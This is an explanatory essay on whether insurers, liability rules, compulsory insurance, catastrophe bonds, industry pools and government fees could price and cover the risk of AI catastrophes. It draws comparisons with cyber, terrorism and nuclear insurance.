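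For cyber insurance, Trout relies on the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 per cent. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused insured losses of about $3 billion, and WannaCry about $60 million. Yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was 32.4 per cent, lower than in earlier years. Premiums stayed stable until 2019.

Those figures show that insurers collected enough to cover claims, but not that they charged the right amount. Trout treats a ratio below 40 per cent as a sign of overpricing, and at 32.4 per cent customers paid about three dollars for every dollar of claims. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes also protected the insurers. The ratio also omits any NotPetya claims made on property policies or other cover that insurers had not written with cyberattacks in mind.

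Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems, and so thinks insurers failed to foresee a pandemic's side effects, not that they failed to price cyber risk. But in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff, two sceptics of AI insurance, date the unexpected surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020. They report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response. If the surge began in 2019, the pandemic can't explain all of it.

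Life insurers came through Covid-19 fairly well because they had models of epidemics and because solvency rules already made many of them hold capital against one. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Many believed that their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled otherwise.

Terrorism insurance is the clearest failure among Trout's examples. Before 11 September 2001, US commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers bore $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices, and Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. The danger had not grown 275-fold, so at least one of those prices was far from fair. Insurers now use models of terrorism risk, but underwriters (the staff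 who decide what to insure and at what price) remain very unsure of them. The present market is also a weak test of private pricing, because the government would pay 80 per cent of an insurer's losses above its deductible after a sufficiently costly attack (Federal Insurance Office, *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026).

Trout's division between recognised and unimagined risks depends partly on hindsight. Terrorists had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, and many of the insurers that paid for lockdowns had tried to exclude pandemics. Insurers knew about both dangers but misjudged how large the loss could be or how much of it their policies covered. They could misjudge an AI catastrophe in the same way, even though experts have described AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons for years.

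The claim that insurers price recognised risks well is also less well supported than it looks. The nuclear case is the only one in which anyone compared the probability implied by premiums with a later record of events. Most of the other evidence concerns profits, and an insurer can profit for decades while undercharging for a disaster that has not yet happened.

### Telling a careful developer from a careless one

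Even an insurer that knew the expected loss for the whole AI industry would have to divide it among developers. Drawing on the history of cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that insurers will do this badly. Cyber insurers mostly assess customers with a questionnaire, which might ask whether they encrypt their data. A company can truthfully answer yes even if its encryption is poorly set up. Checking would take technical experts, and customers who dislike intrusive inspections can go to a competitor. So most cyber insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, where systems are harder to inspect and specialists disagree about which safeguards work.

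Crude prices may keep insurers solvent. Suppose two developers have the same revenue, but one has an expected loss of $5 million a year and the other $15 million. An insurer that charges each of them $10 million a year collects their combined expected loss, but the careful developer pays twice its own.

Trout replies that every new risk lacks data and that this is a poor guide to how well insurers will eventually price it. Insurers can learn about an AI system by attacking it in tests (red-teaming), which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. Cyber insurers have also improved, and some now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form. Even if insurers base premiums only on a company's size and how widely it deploys its products, companies that create more risk by doing more will still pay more. Trout concedes that pricing the risk from an individual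 company's technology will be hard.

Both sides therefore expect crude prices at first, but they disagree about how much the prices will improve. Trout's reply works best for frequent losses, because insurers can check their estimated total against each year's claims. Insurers of autonomous cars, for example, can count crashes, and Schwarcz and Wolff agree that this kind of AI risk may be predictable. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 400 chance of happening each year, nobody can check calibration within a working lifetime, either for one developer or for the industry. Red-teaming also helps less with catastrophes. It can measure how often a model assists with a dangerous request, but to calculate the expected loss, an insurer must also estimate how many people would try, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do.

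### Estimating losses from invented disasters

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. Once a year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. This "data call" has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90 per cent of them respond. The Treasury has used a new scenario every year, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026).

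In the 2024 scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning. The Treasury specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the area of contamination, and asked for estimates of losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that insurers already have the staff and models to produce loss estimates, which ordinary war games do not provide.

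They also consider the objection that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, making it much harder to model than a bomb in one city. They answer in part that a biological weapon or cyberattack does similar kinds of damage whether or not AI was involved, so insurers can reuse what they know. That is persuasive for the size of a loss, at least when the disaster resembles one that insurers have studied.

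The Treasury tells insurers to assume that an attack has happened, so their loss estimates don't account for how likely it is. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion. At odds of 1 in 1,000 a year, a $240 billion loss adds $240 million to the fair annual premium, and at 1 in 100,000 it adds $2.4 million. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. An exercise that copied the Treasury's question could not do that, because insurers would not have to judge how plausible the catastrophe was.

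*Dark Speculation* describes a process in which one team writes scenarios, underwriters working independently of that team estimate both the probability and the loss, and officials combine the results. The team then writes more scenarios to cover catastrophes it had not yet imagined. This would help with the failure that Trout identifies, which is why Trout supports such exercises. The underwriters would still have no claims to learn from, so their probabilities would be expert judgements.

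The two estimates also call for different kinds of scenario. To calculate the loss from an attack, an insurer needs details such as the street corner and the wind speed, but the chance of an attack happening exactly as described is practically zero. A useful probability has to cover a whole class of events, such as any radioactive bomb in a large American city. The insurer then needs the average loss for that class, which one detailed scenario a year can't provide.

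### Covering AI by accident, or not at all

Until recently, most insurers avoided calculating the expected loss from an AI catastrophe. Their general policies covered AI losses because the wording did not exclude them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this "silent AI". Insurers were in effect charging nothing for the risk, as they had for terrorism before 2001.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes a company's general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers asked regulators during 2026 to let them exclude AI. CSIS also cites an April news report that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests.

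Insurers can use an approved exclusion but don't have to. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quoted a lawyer who expected insurers to adopt the forms soon, although nobody would know how widely until customers renewed their policies. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to a think-tank study covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

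Falling prices for liability insurance make some insurers reluctant to exclude AI, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes British insurers that now cover AI explicitly. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026).

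Companies can buy specialist AI cover, but CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance in total.

Lyons attributes the exclusions to the lack of past claims and to the way AI can multiply a mistake, as when a faulty inspection system on a production line passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices. Both are reasons for a large loading or a refusal to insure, whatever the average loss, so the exclusions are not evidence that insurers have calculated a high expected loss. The broad forms exclude everyday errors as well as catastrophes. Insurers could learn to price everyday errors sooner than other AI losses, but an insurer that excludes them will have no claims to learn from.

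## Would compulsory insurance make AI developers bear the risk?

Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder does to other people, who have no say in the price. A premium can therefore be actuarially fair between an AI developer and its insurer and still leave victims with almost nothing. The $300 million policy, for example, would cover only 0.3 per cent of a $100 billion loss. An insurance mandate is a legal duty to carry a stated amount of insurance as a condition of an activity. Supporters hope a mandate would increase the share of losses covered and give insurers a reason to make developers safer.

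### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a developer's models have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost is $1 billion a year. If the developer's assets and insurance total $60 billion, it and its insurers can lose no more than that, so their expected cost is only $60 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be a bargain for the public, but the company would lose money on it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it could not pay all the damages a court could award, and the part it could not pay does not deter it. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, adds that competition further weakens the incentive to take precautions, because a developer that moves money and computing power into safety may fall behind rivals that don't.

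Mandating an extra $2 billion of cover would raise the expected cost to the developer and its insurers only from $60 million to $62 million. For a start-up with $500 million in assets and no insurance, the same cover would raise it from $500,000 to $2.5 million. The case for a mandate on the largest developers therefore depends mostly on what insurers would do to prevent losses. They would also have to do enough to offset moral hazard, since they would pay the first $2 billion in the developer's place.

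Insurers also pay only what the developer legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance will probably not work without liability behind it. If courts hold a developer responsible for only half the harm from a given type of accident, the fair premium for covering it falls by half, but the danger stays the same. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks the law is not yet adequate (Weil 2026, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*).

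### How much cover, and from whom?

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues for compulsory insurance over a system in which developers hire licensed private auditors to certify their safety. An auditor who depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, Weil argues, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay the claims. Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, and insurers would judge which practices were safe. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would require a new assessment.

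Weil would require insurance only for losses that private capital can cover, and concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks. In a large enough catastrophe, the insurer, like the developer, would be unable to pay the damages. So Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

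Weil still expects compulsory insurance to reduce catastrophic risk somewhat, because many precautions against ordinary losses also make catastrophes less likely. Security against model theft is one example. But some precautions only help prevent catastrophes. If a safeguard against engineered pandemics prevents no smaller claims, an insurer with a $300 million limit gains very little by requiring it.

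Trout compares two designs. The first, which is broad and shallow, would require many developers and businesses that use AI to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Trout expects specialist insurers to compete for this business, exclude catastrophes if the law lets them, and wait for claims before studying the risk closely. The largest companies would use captives, which are insurers they own, so no outsider would have money at stake.

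Trout prefers a narrow, deep mandate, under which a few frontier developers would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure. They could not use captive insurers, and their insurers would need a high financial-strength rating.

Trout doubts that insurers would sell much more than $500 million of such cover, so this mandate could amount to a ban on frontier development. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, and to threaten to force insurance companies into a joint pool if the developers do not. A mutual would return any surplus to its members, could borrow their engineers, and would have a reason to pay for safety research that benefits them all.

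Insurers have quoted premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for smaller policies. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The fair premium would be $2 million if the chance of a full claim were 0.1 per cent. Large developers could afford the higher price, but it would make them more careful only if the insurer charged less to those that took precautions.

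A mutual of five developers would also spread risk poorly. Without outside reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy), a $2 billion claim would cost each member $400 million on average. Trout also warns that if courts judge carelessness by comparing a company with its industry, an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep the common standard low, because a higher one would expose more of its members to lawsuits. For this reason, Trout favours strict liability, under which developers would owe damages whether or not they had been careless.

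### The nuclear precedent

The United States already has a scheme of this kind for nuclear power, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant's owner first buys $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to a cap of about $158 million per reactor. They pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (CRS 2025) counts 95 reactors, so this second layer comes to about $15 billion.

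Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. The plant's insurers pay $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors cover the remaining $9.5 billion by paying $100 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total available at more than $16 billion. Above that, the Act limits the industry's liability, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as the third layer.

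The scheme guarantees victims far more money than one plant's policy could, and Trout and colleagues credit it with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market. But Congress also wanted to encourage investment in nuclear power, and a cap on liability frees the owners by law from paying for some of the harm, much as bankruptcy does for an AI developer.

The second layer is also a form of solidarity, since a careful owner pays as much per reactor as a careless one. The government's own fee did not reward care either. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an owner could lower it only by designing a smaller plant.

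Five AI developers would each have to contribute $3 billion to match the $15 billion layer. Even the full nuclear pool would cover less than 2 per cent of a $1 trillion loss.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz dispute the idea that insurers are good private regulators. Trout reports their evidence that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with each other, and encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

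Competition explains part of this. Suppose an insurer spends $3 million on testing that cuts a developer's expected loss from $10 million to $6 million. It must charge $9 million to recover its costs, ignoring other loading, but a rival that spent nothing on testing can insure the developer for $6 million. An insurer that foresees this may not pay for the testing.

Trout replies that a specialised monopoly would escape the problem, because no rival could take the safer customer and a mandate would stop the customer from dropping its cover. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses. Nearly all the prominent successes involve mutuals, whose members have reason to watch each other. Insurers can also strengthen public rules. CSIS describes how insurers grade local governments on how strictly they enforce building codes and base prices on those grades, which gives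 the governments a reason to adopt the codes.

The reply is a good argument against a broad mandate served by competing insurers, and it supports Trout's narrow one. Success elsewhere is less certain to carry over to AI. Mutuals may have worked partly because their members already wanted to cooperate, whereas AI developers are racing each other. Insurers of buildings also see enough fires to learn which rules work, an advantage that insurers of AI catastrophes would lack. And *investigating an insurance for ai startup*, written by would-be founders, concluded that frontier developers were poor customers, since they mostly don't need outside insurance and know far more about their systems than an underwriter does. A mutual could get that knowledge from its members' engineers, but those engineers would work for companies that want low premiums.

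### Paying for losses beyond private capacity

Any mandate to buy private insurance would leave most of a $1 trillion loss uncovered. Several proposals try to charge someone for the rest. The table shows how four of them would divide the $1 billion expected yearly cost from the example. It assumes that the developer's $60 billion is used up before anyone else pays and, for shared liability, that four other developers have $60 billion each.

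| Arrangement | Developer and its insurers | Others | Left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $60m | none | $940m |
| Shared liability | $60m | $240m (other developers) | $700m |
| Catastrophe bond of $500 million | $60m | $0.5m (investors) | $939.5m |
| Government backstop of $100 billion | $60m | $100m (taxpayers) | $840m |
| State fee equal to the full expected loss | $1,000m | none | none, if the state can pay |

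**Shared liability.** Under Friedman's proposal, when a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the rest of the industry covers the excess. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. This could create moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals would help pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has first. That company's expected cost then stays at $60 million, so any improvement has to come from pressure by the other four companies.

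That pressure could be considerable, because each of them also has $60 million a year at stake. But they would need access to a rival's systems to know what to demand. Friedman also suggests an exemption from competition law so that they could agree on safety practices. The money might not be there when victims needed it, since a catastrophe could lower the value of every AI company at once. And a company gets little credit for better safeguards under a formula based on computing power and revenue.

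In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil set out a plan for catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity uses the money to compensate victims, and the investors lose it. Because the money is already set aside, compensation does not depend on anyone's solvency. The return would include a surcharge based on an independent safety index, so safer developers would pay less.

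Reti and Weil assume that five developers each pay $10 million a year. At a yearly return of 10 to 14 per cent, that supports roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover, which they think could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion. If nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, they say, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. A lack of buyers might equally mean that investors disliked the uncertainty, or feared losing money on the bonds just as their technology shares fell. Trout and colleagues warn that somebody must still assess the risk before investors can price it.

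A **government backstop** is a state promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes one as the top layer of a system that also has compulsory private insurance and a shared industry pool. Trout and colleagues argue that the government is already exposed, since it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster, and that a formal promise would let it demand security measures or premiums in return. They contrast the nuclear scheme, which has earned the government modest revenue, with the terrorism programme, which they call a straight subsidy and which may have encouraged moral hazard. A free backstop for AI would help victims but would not improve the developer's incentives.

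To charge developers for uninsurable risk, Trout proposes a fee that they would pay the government before a large training run. The fee would be based on the expected loss from disasters, including those too large to insure, so it would in effect be an actuarially fair premium with no policy limit. Officials would estimate the damage from each disaster and take the probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including developers.

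To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the experts expect 10 per cent of their colleagues to answer "1 in 1,000" but 20 per cent do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, honesty is each expert's best strategy if enough of the others are honest. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee, fining collusion and making sure that most respondents are independent.

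Of these schemes, only the fee could make the developer face the whole $1 billion. But the survey rewards experts for honest answers, which can all be wrong. For a $1 trillion loss, the fee would be $50 million if the experts settled on a probability of 1 in 20,000, and $2.5 billion if they settled on 1 in 400. Trout also recommends tying the fee to the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If the fee depended only on that, careful and careless developers would pay the same for equally large models, the fault Trout found in the nuclear fees.

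**Damages for near misses.** Weil would instead have courts charge for catastrophes that nearly happened. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he imagines a system that does limited harm but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect those risks.

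Filan attributes to US regulators a value of $10 million per life. At that value, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion, and the second, for a world population of eight billion, has an expected cost of $80 billion. A single award for the total of $81 billion would bankrupt the developer with $60 billion. Weil would spread the total over the smaller cases in which victims could collect damages. If courts expected ten such cases, the developer would owe $8.1 billion of it in each.

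Trout objects that such cases may be hard to find, that courts' estimates would vary widely, and that developers might spend more on lawyers than on safety. On the variation, Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This reply does not help if a catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first. US courts also generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how large these can be relative to ordinary damages. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that the changes are "big asks" of courts and more likely to come from legislators.

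### When nobody would be left to claim

Ordinary insurance does not work for extinction, because the insurer would never have to pay. Its expected payout is therefore zero, and so is the actuarially fair premium. Soares (2023), in *apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on ai*, concludes that developers would have to pay everyone at risk in advance for being allowed to endanger them.

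One commenter on the post estimated that the payments would come to about $100 billion a year over 77 years, or roughly $12.50 a year for each person alive. The estimate uses a forecast of a 0.38 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 and values the world at 20 times its yearly output. The commenter noted that the figure is far too low because it leaves out the value of human life, but also worried that a full charge could block a technology with a small chance of disaster and a very large chance of enormous benefits.

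Soares agreed that the scheme was underspecified and said it was not meant as a policy. He argued that imposing a risk on people without being able to compensate them resembles theft, even to someone who otherwise wants little regulation. Paying in advance solves the problem of collecting after extinction, but it doesn't settle what to do about people who would refuse $12.50 or any other sum.

### The market and the law in late 2026

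Private insurers are still far from offering $2 billion of catastrophe cover to one developer. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. He thinks insurers cannot price the simultaneous claims that a fault in a widely used model would bring.

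Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on incident data, catastrophe models and safety standards. The colleagues include Kalinich, staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, so several work for companies that might sell, arrange or buy the cover. Not every author endorses every claim. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, review members' accidents and pool safety research. All three authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

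US legislators have so far shown more interest in auditors than in insurance. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil says Congress would have to amend it to require insurance. California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, failed this session. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five approved certifiers, whose approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

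By August, three states had passed laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). With federal legislation moving slowly, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) described lawsuits as one of the main ways to get compensation in the near term.
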